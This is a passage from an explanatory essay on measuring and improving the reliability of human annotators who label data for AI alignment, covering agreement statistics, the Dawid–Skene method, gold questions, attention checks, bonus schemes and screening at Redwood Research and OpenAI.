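If 0.701 describes the data after the cut, alpha before it was about 0.47, which would mean that people often disagreed about these comparisons. If 0.701 describes the data before the cut, the published samples have an alpha of about 0.99, which would mean that nearly all the disagreement was in the samples the researchers removed. Both estimates assume that each removed sample had three different labels and that the three labels were equally common overall. Neither result would be a fault in a test set, where clear answers are useful, but someone who wants to know how much people agree about such comparisons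 needs the figure from before the cut.

Selection can strongly affect agreement, as in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. For each pair of responses, HelpSteer3 kept only the three closest scores, and only if these differed by no more than 2. The scale runs from −3 to 3 without a zero, so at least three out of five scores have the same sign, and scores with the same sign can't differ by more than 2. The rule therefore can't remove any pair with five scores, even if all five annotators scored at random.

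Annotators who click at random would also appear to agree once the researchers keep only the closest three scores. Any two random clickers favour the same response only half the time, but the three whose scores are kept all favour the same response in at least 93% of pairs of responses. Keeping the closest scores may be a sensible way to reduce the effect of an outlier on the average, but researchers would learn very little about the annotators from an agreement figure based on those scores. They have to calculate agreement from all the original scores.

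### Working out who is reliable

The agreement rate between two annotators can't show which of them is more accurate, but the rates among three often can. In an invented project with two equally common labels, Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben and Cara are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Ann agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, while Ben and Cara agree with each other on 52%.

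A manager who sees only these three percentages can recover everyone's reliability. First, rescale each agreement rate so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, by doubling it and subtracting 1. This gives 0.16 for Ann and Ben, 0.16 for Ann and Cara, and 0.04 for Ben and Cara. If reliability is rescaled in the same way, each of these numbers is the product of two people's scores. So:

(Ann's score)² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64

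Ann's score is 0.8, which means that she is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for Ben and Cara. (A score of −0.8 would also fit, because the agreement rates would be the same if all three were wrong as often as they are now right. The manager has to assume that people generally do better than chance.)

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method that handles many annotators, any number of categories and different kinds of error. As Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, summarise it, the method infers the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. It works in four steps:

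1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each annotator gave each answer for each true label.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label, so that more reliable people count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

After the first round, the guesses are probabilities. An item that is 70% likely to be A counts as 0.7 of an A and 0.3 of a B when the method next estimates the error rates. The calculation in step 3 is:

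P(true label is k) ∝ (share of items whose true label is k) × (product, over annotators, of the probability that each would give the label they gave if k were true)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and the results are scaled to add up to 100%.

If the two labels are equally common and each person has a single reliability r, step 3 becomes a weighted vote. Each person's weight is ln(r / (1 − r)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Ann's weight is ln 9 = 2.20. Ben and Cara have ln 1.5 = 0.41 each, or 0.81 together, so Ann outvotes them. When both disagree with her, she is right 80% of the time. Six people as reliable as Ben would be needed to outvote her. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of 0, and someone who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so their label counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

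The method isn't given these reliabilities at the start. The table shows how its estimates of them change in the invented project, assuming enough items for random variation to average out.

| Round | Ann's estimated reliability | Ben's and Cara's | Chance that Ann is right when both disagree with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (from majority vote) | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| 3 | 77% | 67% | 45% |
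| 6 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| End | 90% | 60% | 80% |

Majority vote overestimates the accuracy of Ben and Cara, because their own votes help decide which labels count as correct. But Ann agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other, so her vote gradually gains weight. By the sixth round, it narrowly outweighs their two votes combined. The estimates need many more rounds to settle, but a computer can run these quickly. In this project, majority vote gets 79% of the items right, and the final estimates get 90%.

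Keeping separate error rates for each true label helps with annotators like the worker at Google Health. If 2.4% of images show disease, someone who always answers "healthy" is right 97.6% of the time. A single reliability figure would give this person a weight of 3.7, far more than Ann's. Separate rates show that they are just as likely to answer "healthy" when there is disease as when there isn't, so their label has no effect on the result.

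### Where the method breaks down

Ben and Cara's 52% agreement is the hardest figure in the example to measure. If they share only 50 items, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 52% from 50%. Reducing it to half a point would take about 10,000 shared items. Good annotators are easier to assess because their agreement is far from 50%. If three people are each right 90% of the time, any two of them agree on 82% of items.

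In many alignment datasets, few items have labels from more than one person. In Redwood's training data, 89% of the passages had only one label. A team could estimate annotators' reliability from the other 11%, but it would have no second label to help correct the single-label passages.

More overlap doesn't help if people make the same mistakes. Suppose Ben and Cara copy their answers from the same source, which is right 60% of the time. They agree with each other on every item, and each still agrees with Ann on 58%. The calculation above would then put Ben's and Cara's accuracy at 100% and Ann's at only 58%. People can produce the same pattern without copying, for example if they share a false belief or a taste for long answers. The method assumes that people's errors are independent once the true label is fixed, and for preference labels this assumption is often the weakest part of the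 argument.

The method also assumes that a true label exists, so it can mistake a minority's sincere view for unreliability, as MACE did in Ivey and colleagues' simulations. The pathology team's ambiguous question would cause a similar problem, because when workers split almost evenly between two readings, a small majority could decide which one the method treats as true.

Despite these problems, the method suits alignment questions that have a right answer and that several people have judged independently, such as whether a line of algebra is correct. For open preferences, a low reliability estimate is a better reason to review someone's work than to discard it.

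### Asking the same person twice

Repeating questions avoids the problem of differing tastes because it compares each annotator only with themselves. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many repeated items a team would need and compares this method with having an expert check the labels.

They assume that an annotator pays attention to a share η of the items and picks at random on the rest. An attentive annotator might still change their mind, and δ/2 is the chance that they do. The probability of giving the same answer twice is then:

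P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

For an expert check, the probability of a match is:

P(agrees with the expert) = 1/2 + ηc/2

Here c measures how strongly the annotator and the expert favor the same response. If each of them would choose response A with probability 0.7, c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. If each would choose A with probability 0.95, c is 0.81.

The table uses these formulas to compare an annotator who always pays attention with one who does so 80% of the time. The last column is a rough count of the checks a manager would need to tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

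| Check | Agreement if always attentive | If attentive 80% of the time | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | 110 |
| Expert, clear pairs (c = 0.81) | 90.5% | 82.4% | 190 |
| Expert, close pairs (c = 0.16) | 58% | 56.4% | 10,000 |

When the items in a pair are close in quality, even a perfectly attentive annotator often disagrees with the expert, so carelessness barely changes the number of disagreements. Repeated items avoid most of this problem.

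Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They calculated the lowest error rate that any expert check could achieve, even one that used the true probability of each preference. They estimated those probabilities for four preference datasets, in some cases with reward models. For three of the datasets, PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, it took between 100 and 500 checked labels to bring the error down to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. The researchers point out that someone who produces 1,000 labels a week would need a few hundred checks a week. A company that could afford this could pay the experts to do the labelling instead.

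The researchers then compared this best case for experts with a pessimistic estimate for repeated items. Repeated items still did better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU, where most preferences are close to even. However, the comparison assumes that the model of annotators is correct. They didn't ask any real people to label the same items twice, so the results show what would happen if careless annotators chose at random.

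Many careless annotators would probably pass a test of repeated items, which checks whether a person gives the same answer to the same item twice. Someone who always picks the longer response would get a perfect score, and so would someone who marks every image as healthy. Swapping the positions of the two responses when an item is repeated would at least catch a person who always clicks on the left. Annotators might also recognise a repeated item and try to remember their earlier answer, which would make them look more attentive than they were.

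It is also hard to know what score to expect from a careful person. The careful annotator in the earlier example contradicts themselves on 10% of repeated questions because of true ties (η = 1, δ = 0.2). Someone who never changes their mind when attentive but clicks at random on 20% of items (η = 0.8, δ = 0) gets the same score. Repeated items alone can't separate these two explanations. Giving several people the same repeated items would help, because true ties should make all of them inconsistent.

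### Users as annotators

These checks are of little use when the annotators are a chatbot's own users. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li see an advantage in this, because users are often the best judges of answers to their own questions. But each user asks something different, so users don't judge the same items, and a company can't easily make people answer the same question twice.

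Their solution is to have two different models write the responses. If model A is better than model B, attentive users should choose A more often than B, while people who click at random should choose each about half the time. The formula for a user's choices is:

P(user chooses A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where η is again the user's level of attention and μ is the share of comparisons that A would win if everyone were attentive. If μ is 0.74, a user with η = 0.98 chooses A about 37 times out of 50, and one with η = 0.2 about 27 times. These counts overlap by chance. If a company kept everyone who chose A at least 32 times, it would wrongly keep roughly one in eight of the inattentive users and lose about one in twenty of the attentive ones.

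Like the Dawid–Skene method, Cai and Li's algorithm alternates between two estimates. It estimates each user's attention from their choices, uses the results to estimate how attention varies across all users, and repeats. It needs outside information about μ, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 and a mostly random one with μ = 1 and η = 0.2 both choose A 60% of the time. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons. This may be too few, since with 40 comparisons and a true value of 0.74, the standard error is about 0.07.

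The researchers tested the idea on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, with a reward model standing in for human judgement. When a user was attentive, they chose the response with the higher reward score, and otherwise they chose at random. The researchers kept the 80% of users whom the algorithm rated most attentive and used those users' choices to train the model Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it with direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on preference labels without first building a reward model.

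In the four main tests, which used two sets of prompts and two mixes of users, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained one from 63% to 67%, from 58% to 64%, from 67% to 73%, and from 67% to 68%. The one-point gain could be noise.

Another test varied the gap between the two models that wrote the responses. The last column shows the results of filtering by users' true attention levels, which a real company couldn't see.

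| Models writing the responses | Stronger model wins (μ) | Win rate, all users | Win rate, filtered users | Win rate, filtered by true attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the same model wrote both responses, the filter achieved nothing, as the formula predicts. A large gap between the two responses makes inattentive users easier to spot, but Cai and Li warn that it can make the training data less useful because the losing responses are poor. Removing about 20% of users works well when most are attentive, and a less attentive population needs a stricter threshold.

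The simulation shows that the algorithm can find users who click at random when everyone else shares the same taste, but it can't show how well this would work on real users. Cai and Li used the same reward model to determine what attentive users preferred and to score the results. Every attentive user would also have made the same choice on the same pair.

Real users could look inattentive for other reasons. Someone who asks easy questions may get two good answers and have little reason to prefer model A. Someone who likes short answers may often choose model B if it writes less. If μ is assumed to be 0.98, a fully attentive user who chooses A 60% of the time would have an estimated attention level of about 0.2. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when μ varies between them. This could help with the user who asks easy questions, but it would help with the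 one who likes short answers only if the company could group users by taste, and users' choices alone may not distinguish an unusual taste from random clicking.

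## Questions with known answers

A gold question is an item with a known answer that a company mixes into an annotator's ordinary work. With gold questions, the company can score one annotator without needing a second, and can more easily tell unusual taste from random clicking. Unlike agreement scores, gold questions can avoid penalising people for sincere disagreement, because someone with unusual views about harm can still recognise a false date. Each gold question must have a right answer, either as a matter of fact or because the company's guidelines settle it.

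### Writing and hiding the questions

Experts can supply the answers by labelling a sample of real items. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, cites a 2011 argument that this is difficult and costly, and that companies can build new questions from data they have already checked. For example, changing the correct line 5x = 6x − 14 in the algebra solution to 5x = 6x − 7 creates a question whose answer is known to be "negative".

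Software can also turn ordinary items into gold questions once enough annotators agree on them. Potato's *Quality Control Features*, part of the manual for an annotation program, gives an example setting that requires three annotators to agree unanimously. If three independent annotators are each right 90% of the time on a two-way choice, about 1 in 700 of the resulting gold questions would have a wrong answer. If they are each right 60% of the time, nearly 1 in 4 would. Shared mistakes are worse, since three people who all believe that the Sieve of Eratosthenes finds group generators would put that belief into the answer key, and the software would then mark mathematicians' correct answers wrong. Potato leaves automated raters out of the count because tools that draw on the same reference database make the same errors.

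The mix of correct answers in the test also matters. The fast worker at Google Health would pass almost any test with the natural mix of mostly healthy images. On a test with 10 healthy and 10 diseased images, someone who always answers "healthy" scores 10 out of 20. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* reports a 2010 finding that work was most precise when the answers to the gold questions were evenly spread.

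Gold questions normally look like the other items in the queue, and annotators don't learn which ones they were. Potato's example settings insert one after every 20 items and record the result silently. Annotators may come to recognise gold questions if a company has only a small set or keeps reusing it. *On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) recommends that researchers disclose how they chose their gold questions, how often the questions appeared and what score they required. Without these details, readers can't learn much from a statement that every annotator "passed quality control".

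### Attention checks

An attention check includes the answer to select, so it tests whether the annotator read the text. One of Potato's examples is "Please select 'Positive' for this item to verify you are reading carefully." A gold question doesn't include the answer, so it also tests whether the annotator can do the task. Potato's gold questions include a review describing the service as "absolutely terrible", which the annotator has to classify as negative.

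An annotator who reads every word and then picks the longer response will pass every attention check. A careless annotator may pass too, because the check's instruction stands out from the ordinary items. The example settings for the annotation program Potato insert a check every 10 items, issue a warning after 2 failures and block the annotator after 5. Someone clicking at random among three labels would fail about two-thirds of the checks and so label about 75 items before being blocked. The program can also fail anyone who answers a check in under 3 seconds, whatever their answer.

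### How many questions a test needs

Even good annotators get some gold questions wrong, and poor ones can do well by luck. The table shows how likely annotators of different accuracy are to pass each of two tests, assuming all questions are equally hard and each person's errors are independent.

| Annotator is right | 20 questions, pass mark 16 | 5 questions, pass mark 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 96% | 92% |
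| 80% | 63% | 74% |
| 70% | 24% | 53% |
| 60% | 5% | 34% |
| 50% (guessing between two) | 0.6% | 19% |

A 20-question test separates strong from weak annotators far better than a 5-question test when both require 80% correct answers. On the 20-question test, an annotator who is right 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of failing, and one who is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing. On the 5-question test, the weaker annotator's chance of passing rises to about 34%. Neither test separates annotators who are right 80% of the time from those who are right 70% of the time very well.

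How strongly a failed test suggests a bad annotator depends on the share of bad annotators in the pool. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 annotators are right 90% of the time and the other 100 are right 60% of the time. About 134 people would fail the longer test, including 39 good annotators. About 140 would fail the shorter one, and more than half of those would be good. If a company gives a new 20-question test every week and dismisses anyone who fails once, it will lose 36% of its good annotators by chance in ten weeks.

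Even a few mistakes in the answer key can make a good annotator much more likely to fail. If the key is wrong on 2 of the 20 questions, and each question has two possible answers, the good annotator's chance of failing rises from 4% to 23%.

Companies also have to decide how many gold questions to use. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, cite a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a person produces, so 400 labels would call for 20. The rule comes from work on estimation tasks, such as guessing the price of a product, so it is only a starting point for other kinds of label. In Potato's example settings, an annotator is judged after 10 gold questions and must get at least 70% of them right. Someone who is right 60% of the time would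 pass 38% of the time. With one gold question for every 20 items, the annotator is judged only after about 200 items.

As with expert checks of preference labels, a test needs fewer questions when the answers are very clear. If any attentive person would get every question right, someone who is attentive only 80% of the time will get 10% of them wrong. A 29-question test that allows no errors would catch this person 95% of the time and never fail someone who is always attentive.

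### Paying a bonus for passing

These calculations treat accuracy as fixed, but an annotator who knows the pass mark may work only hard enough to reach it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models this as a game between a company and an annotator. The company first announces how it will pay, and the annotator then chooses a level of effort, θ, which the company can't see.

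For preference labels, one version of the model adds θ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ(r(A) − r(B))))

An annotator making full effort (θ = 1) follows the ordinary formula, and one making no effort (θ = 0) chooses at random. If A leads by 2 points, the annotator has an 88% chance of choosing A at full effort and 73% at half effort (θ = 0.5).

The company estimates each annotator's effort, θ, as the value that makes their answers to n gold questions most probable. Everyone receives a base payment, and anyone whose estimated effort reaches a cut-off also receives a bonus. Each annotator chooses θ to best balance expected pay against the burden of working harder.

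If effort were fixed at some level above the cut-off, the chance of failing would shrink exponentially as the number of questions, n, grows. But an annotator who is almost certain to pass can ease off a little and still almost certainly pass. They keep easing off until the next small reduction would cost as much in lost bonus as it saves in effort. With more questions, the company measures effort more precisely, so the annotator can safely work closer to the cut-off.

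The balance is easiest to see in a simple case, where each gold answer receives a quality score that averages θ and has a standard deviation of 1. If m is the margin between the annotator's effort and the cut-off, the annotator stops easing off when:

bonus × √(n / 2π) × exp(−n·m² / 2) = cost of one more unit of effort

The left side of the equation is the expected bonus the annotator would gain from one more unit of effort. Solving the equation gives a margin of roughly √(log n / n). The random error in the company's estimate is about 1/√n, so the margin is only about √(log n) times that error, a factor that grows very slowly with n. The chance of failing then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

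The next table applies the formula to an annotator for whom the bonus is worth exactly one more unit of effort. The middle column shows what would happen if they kept the effort they chose for the 25-question test.

| Gold questions | Chance of failing, effort fixed | Chance of failing, effort adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 4.8% |
| 400 | 0.0001% | 2.1% |

The company can get the effort it wants by placing the cut-off a little below that level. It still pays for the remaining uncertainty, because some people who work as hard as it asks will miss the bonus through bad luck, and people who dislike risk want higher pay to accept that chance. Liu and colleagues prove that this uncertainty, measured as the variance of the pass-or-fail result, can shrink at the rate 1/√(n log n), and that no test of this kind can guarantee a faster rate across all the cases their assumptions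 allow. The gap between what the company gets and what it would get if it could dictate effort shrinks at the same rate.

Paying annotators in proportion to their average score closes the gap faster, at the rate 1/n. Liu and colleagues still see an advantage in the pass mark because it gives the company clearer control over annotators' effort. The rates alone don't show which scheme is cheaper for a test of, for example, 50 questions. Both results also assume that accuracy depends only on effort, so they don't account for annotators who try hard but don't know the answer.

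Some payment rules are meant to encourage annotators to admit what they don't know. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes one that lets annotators skip questions. Each correct answer to a gold question multiplies the payment, and each skipped one reduces it. In a hypothetical version, a correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1.2, a skip multiplies it by 0.9 and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. Annotators who want the highest expected bonus should then answer only when they are at least 75% sure. Because they don't know which questions are gold, they should apply this rule to every question.

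### Two criteria and a test on 90 annotators

Liu and colleagues draw two practical criteria from their model. Gold questions should have answers that are certain, because a wrong answer to a debatable question could mean either low effort or a different opinion. They should also look like the ordinary items and come from the same mix, or annotators could make an effort only on the gold questions. This second criterion conflicts with the advice to spread the answers evenly, since a gold set with many diseased images would stand out if most of the ordinary images are healthy.

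To find such questions cheaply, they use a reward model. For each pair of responses, it estimates the probability p that people would prefer the first, and its certainty is:

certainty = 2 × |p − 1/2|

A pair with p = 0.5 scores 0, and a pair with p = 0.99 scores 0.98. The company takes the highest-scoring pairs, which experts can then check. The researchers tried this on six preference datasets. In most of them, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the pairs in the most certain tenth. The researchers describe all six datasets as human preferences, but the labels in one, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4's ratings.

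They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, a site where researchers hire participants. Each person compared nine pairs of responses to questionable requests, such as how to smuggle weapons through customs, and chose the safer response in each. Two of the nine were gold questions. Everyone received £1, and those who answered both gold questions correctly received another £0.50. The task description mentioned the bonus and the test. For 45 people, the gold questions were ordinary pairs that the reward model had picked. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. The table shows how often people chose the right response on the other seven pairs.

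| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appearance | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that ordinary-looking gold questions influence behaviour more strongly. But the experiment compares people who passed with people who failed, and careful people would do better on both the gold questions and the rest even if the test didn't affect anyone's behaviour. Suppose two-thirds of annotators are right 97% of the time, the rest are right 77% of the time, and the bonus doesn't change either rate. Those who pass two gold questions would then get an average of 92.2% of the other items right, and those who fail would get 81.5%, which is almost exactly what the researchers found.

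The results therefore support using gold questions to sort people. They provide no evidence about incentives, because every participant faced gold questions and could earn a bonus. To test incentives, a study would randomly assign some people to work without them and compare the accuracy of everyone in each group, including those who failed.

The evidence that ordinary-looking questions sort people better is also weak. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, which is less than a third of one answer out of seven. Even if about half of each group had passed, this difference would have a standard error of about 5 points. One of the instructed questions may also have penalised careful people. To pass it, they had to select a response that recommended posting hurtful comments about a former partner, although the general instructions were to choose the safer response. Someone who followed the general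 instructions would have failed the check but could still have done well on the other seven pairs.

### Evidence that checks change behaviour

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, provide better evidence about bonuses because they randomly assigned workers to payment schemes. In their first experiment, 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk looked for 20 typos planted in an article. The base pay was $0.50, and some people could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that others found. They found 1.3 more typos, on average, than people with no bonus.

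Giving everyone the extra $1 had the same effect, but it cost $1.50 per person instead of $0.97. The researchers suspect that workers already saw their base pay as depending on quality, because clients on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work. When they guaranteed the base pay to anyone who found a single typo, people with no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos.

The size of the bonus and the pass mark also mattered. A bonus of $0.05 had little or no effect. Pass marks of 25% and 75% both seemed to improve the work, although the evidence for 25% was weaker, and a pass mark of 100% did not clearly help. In one comparison, people who had to find 5 typos found 1.9 fewer than people who had to find 25% of what others found, although 25% never amounted to more than 5 typos. This fits the idea that annotators aim for the pass mark they have in mind. But the people with the fixed target didn't stop reading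 any earlier, so they may have reduced their effort in some other way.

Bonuses also helped when people had to spot differences between pairs of images. They had no clear effect on two transcription tasks, even though the researchers scored those against gold answers. For handwriting, workers without a bonus already got 95% of words right, so there was little room to improve. For recordings of people with strong accents, workers without a bonus got only 75% right, but bonuses didn't help at any of the three pass marks tested. Ho and colleagues think that bonuses work when extra effort improves the result. People who spent longer tended to do better on the typos and images, but not on the transcriptions.

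Alignment labeling probably includes some tasks where extra effort improves the work and others where it doesn't. A bonus could persuade someone to look up where Spain won Euro 2024, but it won't teach them number theory. Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay and checking whether people who take more time produce better work. This costs little, although people who take longer may differ in other ways.

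Hettiachchi and colleagues compared work with and without gold questions on a task where people drew boxes around the faces in photographs. The score measured how closely their boxes overlapped with the correct ones. Without gold questions, the average score was 73.7 out of 100. The researchers then added what they call visible gold, where workers who finished a test image learned that it had been a test and saw their mistakes beside the correct boxes. With one test image for every four others, the average score rose to 75.5. Paying a bonus for good test results instead of warning people about poor ones made no significant difference.

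A later version raised the score to 79.3. It showed workers a running score, paid bonuses at two levels, tested people again when they did badly and blocked those who failed three tests in a row. Some of the gain probably came from a change in who did the work, because blocked workers stopped contributing and others in the visible-gold groups appear to have left when they encountered the tests. Some may have come from workers learning from the test images. The baseline came from only 24 people, so a few unusual workers could also have affected the comparison.

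Quality fell as people labelled more images if they had no gold questions or had them only at the start, but it held steady if the tests continued. This is the best sign of a change in behaviour, though it could partly reflect weaker workers leaving.

Feedback on preference labels would also teach annotators to share the company's taste. This is useful when they are supposed to answer as the designers would, but it defeats the purpose if the company wants their own opinions.

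### When annotators correct an AI's draft

Some companies have an AI system fill in a draft label for the annotator to check. If the drafts are right 99% of the time, someone who approves every one will get about 99% of ordinary gold questions right. (An annotator who secretly uses a chatbot that answers gold questions correctly creates a similar problem.)

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, calculate how this affects pay. Suppose an annotator who makes effort e, from 0 to 1, catches a wrong draft with probability e, and that this effort costs them e²/2. If p is the share of drafts that are wrong and R is the reward for each correct label, the annotator's best choice is e = pR, up to a maximum of 1. To get an effort of 0.8, the company must pay 8 per correct label when 10% of drafts are wrong and 80 when 1% are wrong. Scoring only a random sample of the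 items doesn't help, because the reward for each scored item then has to rise. Yin, Su and Li prove that some increase is unavoidable under any rule that bases pay only on accuracy and pays more for higher accuracy, though cleverer rules might need a much smaller increase.

Their solution is for the company to plant errors by showing a draft it knows is wrong on a random share of items and paying a bonus to anyone who corrects it. If it does this on one item in ten and pays a bonus of 8, the annotator again chooses an effort of 0.8. The expected bonus is only 0.64 per item, and it stays the same however accurate the AI becomes. The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing drafts that annotators have already corrected.

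In tests with simulated annotators who followed the formulas exactly, this approach and a better choice of which items to label together cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 70% to 80%. Real people may not know how often the drafts are wrong or adjust their effort so precisely.

### Easy questions and hard labels

Questions with certain answers are usually easy, and a good score on easy questions may be a poor guide to accuracy on hard ones. If ambiguity raised the odds of an error ninefold, as in the experiment by Chew and colleagues, an annotator who gets 95% of clear items right would get only about 68% of ambiguous ones right. The Prolific experiment doesn't test this, because Liu and colleagues also chose the other seven pairs to have clear answers.

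Easy gold questions can catch inattentive annotators, but they can't identify who knows that the Sieve of Eratosthenes is the wrong algorithm, because all five annotators in that example might pass. A question can be hard for annotators and still have a certain answer if an expert has verified it, but a reward model's certainty is a poor guide to such questions. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) advises companies that use gold questions as an entry test to cover the different kinds of question in the job. This is sensible for hidden gold questions too.

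A reward model that picks the questions can also favour annotators who share its biases. Suppose it has learned to give longer responses an extra 1.4 points. When the longer response is better by 3 points, the model scores it 4.4 points higher, which gives 99% confidence. When the shorter one is better by 3 points, the model scores it only 1.6 points higher, which gives 83% confidence. If the model keeps only the pairs with the highest confidence, the longer response will be the right answer to nearly every gold question, and an annotator who always picks the longer one will pass.

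Expert review wouldn't fix this, because every answer in the set would be correct. The set is missing questions where the shorter response wins. A company could correct for length by choosing equal numbers of questions where the shorter response wins and where the longer one does, but it would first have to suspect that the model had a length bias.

The Prolific experiment couldn't have revealed such a problem either. A reward model trained on the same dataset gave both gold answers a probability above 99.99%, and the researchers kept the other seven pairs only if a reward model's scores strongly favoured the dataset's label. An annotator with the same biases as the models would have looked accurate on all nine. To check for this, researchers would need a separate set of items that experts had chosen and labelled without seeing any model's scores.

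## Tiers of trust: entry tests, reviewers and final judges

Few projects can afford to have experts label everything, so most give the bulk of the labeling to ordinary annotators and keep the experts for tests, checks and disputes. This divides a team into tiers of trust, which differ in whose label prevails when two people disagree, who checks whose work, and who may change the guidelines. The same person doesn't always have all three powers. For example, a contractor may correct colleagues' labels but be unable to rewrite the confusing instruction that causes most of the errors.

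### Redwood Research's injury labels

Redwood Research's 2022 injury project shows how these powers can work together. Ziegler and colleagues recruited contractors through Upwork (a site for freelancers), a labelling vendor and a Facebook post. Over 100 people labelled passages, but 25 of them supplied more than 95% of the labels. If the first training set of 166,210 passages followed this pattern, each of these 25 judged about 6,300 passages on average, so one person's misunderstanding could affect thousands of labels.

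Redwood's staff wrote the guidelines, which had to settle many odd cases. Surge AI, the vendor, mentions whether a hard shove is violent and whether a zombie counts as a living person. To meet Redwood's definition, the last sentence of a passage had to introduce a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveal that an existing one was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, an interview with Filan, Ziegler said the team wanted a task that needs human judgement because developers will eventually face goals that they can't define formally.

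New annotators had to match the staff's answers on ten passages. This is a strict test, since someone who is right 95% of the time would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Staff also audited some finished labels and didn't tell annotators where a passage came from. After that, the rules depended on how Redwood planned to use the passage.

| | Training passages | Test passages |
|---|---|---|
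| Labels per passage | One for 89%, two or more for the rest | Two |
| If the labels differ | A staff label wins, then the most common answer, then the more injurious one | A more trusted auditor decides |
| Possible answers | Yes, no or unsure | Yes or no |

When one contractor answered "yes" and another "no" about a training passage that no staff member had labelled, Redwood counted the passage as an injury. It also counted every "unsure" in the training data as an injury. Redwood deliberately accepted more false alarms because it wanted a cautious injury detector.

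The auditor settled the 391 disagreements about ordinary test passages and the 351 about rewritten ones. Two contractors other than the writer judged each rewritten test passage. Redwood had good reason to separate writing from labelling, because early in the collection of training rewrites, annotators found a clear injury in only 40% of them and were unsure about another 30%. Staff showed the writers how annotators had labelled some of their passages, and by the end the share with a clear injury had risen to 70%.

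### Screening at OpenAI, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI's early preference projects also put researchers in the top tier, but how much contact the researchers had with annotators varied a lot. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI handled quality control and adapted its usual system to return labels very quickly. Annotators picked the best of four texts, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. The researchers later checked the data and agreed with annotators 44% of the time on one task and 38% on another. They concluded that the labels contained a useful signal but were not as good as their own.

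The next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), was much more hands-on. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few annotators, discussed disagreements with them, and drafted instructions for a larger group. During paid training, new annotators sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing.

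*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the screening of labelers for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to spot offensive speech. The researchers asked for this list partly because they could not legally choose a diverse team directly. They made the final selection by judgement, and the team had about 40 contractors.

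For the math labels, Lightman and colleagues tested annotators on 30 problems in which researchers had already marked the wrong steps. In each of the ten rounds that followed, they mixed in 10 to 20 more such problems. They used the results to remove people whose work had become too poor and to write lessons about common mistakes.

| | Summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 | Math steps, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
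| Entry | Minimum speed and agreement with researchers | About 75% agreement with researchers and 6 out of 7 for written replies | 75% agreement with researchers on 30 problems |
| Contact | Chat room, office hours, video calls | Training and a chat room | Lessons on common mistakes |
| Reported agreement | 73% with researchers, 72% among annotators | 73% among annotators | The 75% required for entry |

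The entry test for math steps was far more lenient than Redwood's. The table below gives the chance of passing each test if every question counts equally and an annotator's errors are independent. Scoring at least 75% on 30 questions requires 23 right answers.

| Annotator is right | All 10 correct | At least 23 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 90% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 60% | Almost 100% |
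| 90% | 35% | 99% |
| 80% | 11% | 76% |
| 70% | 3% | 28% |

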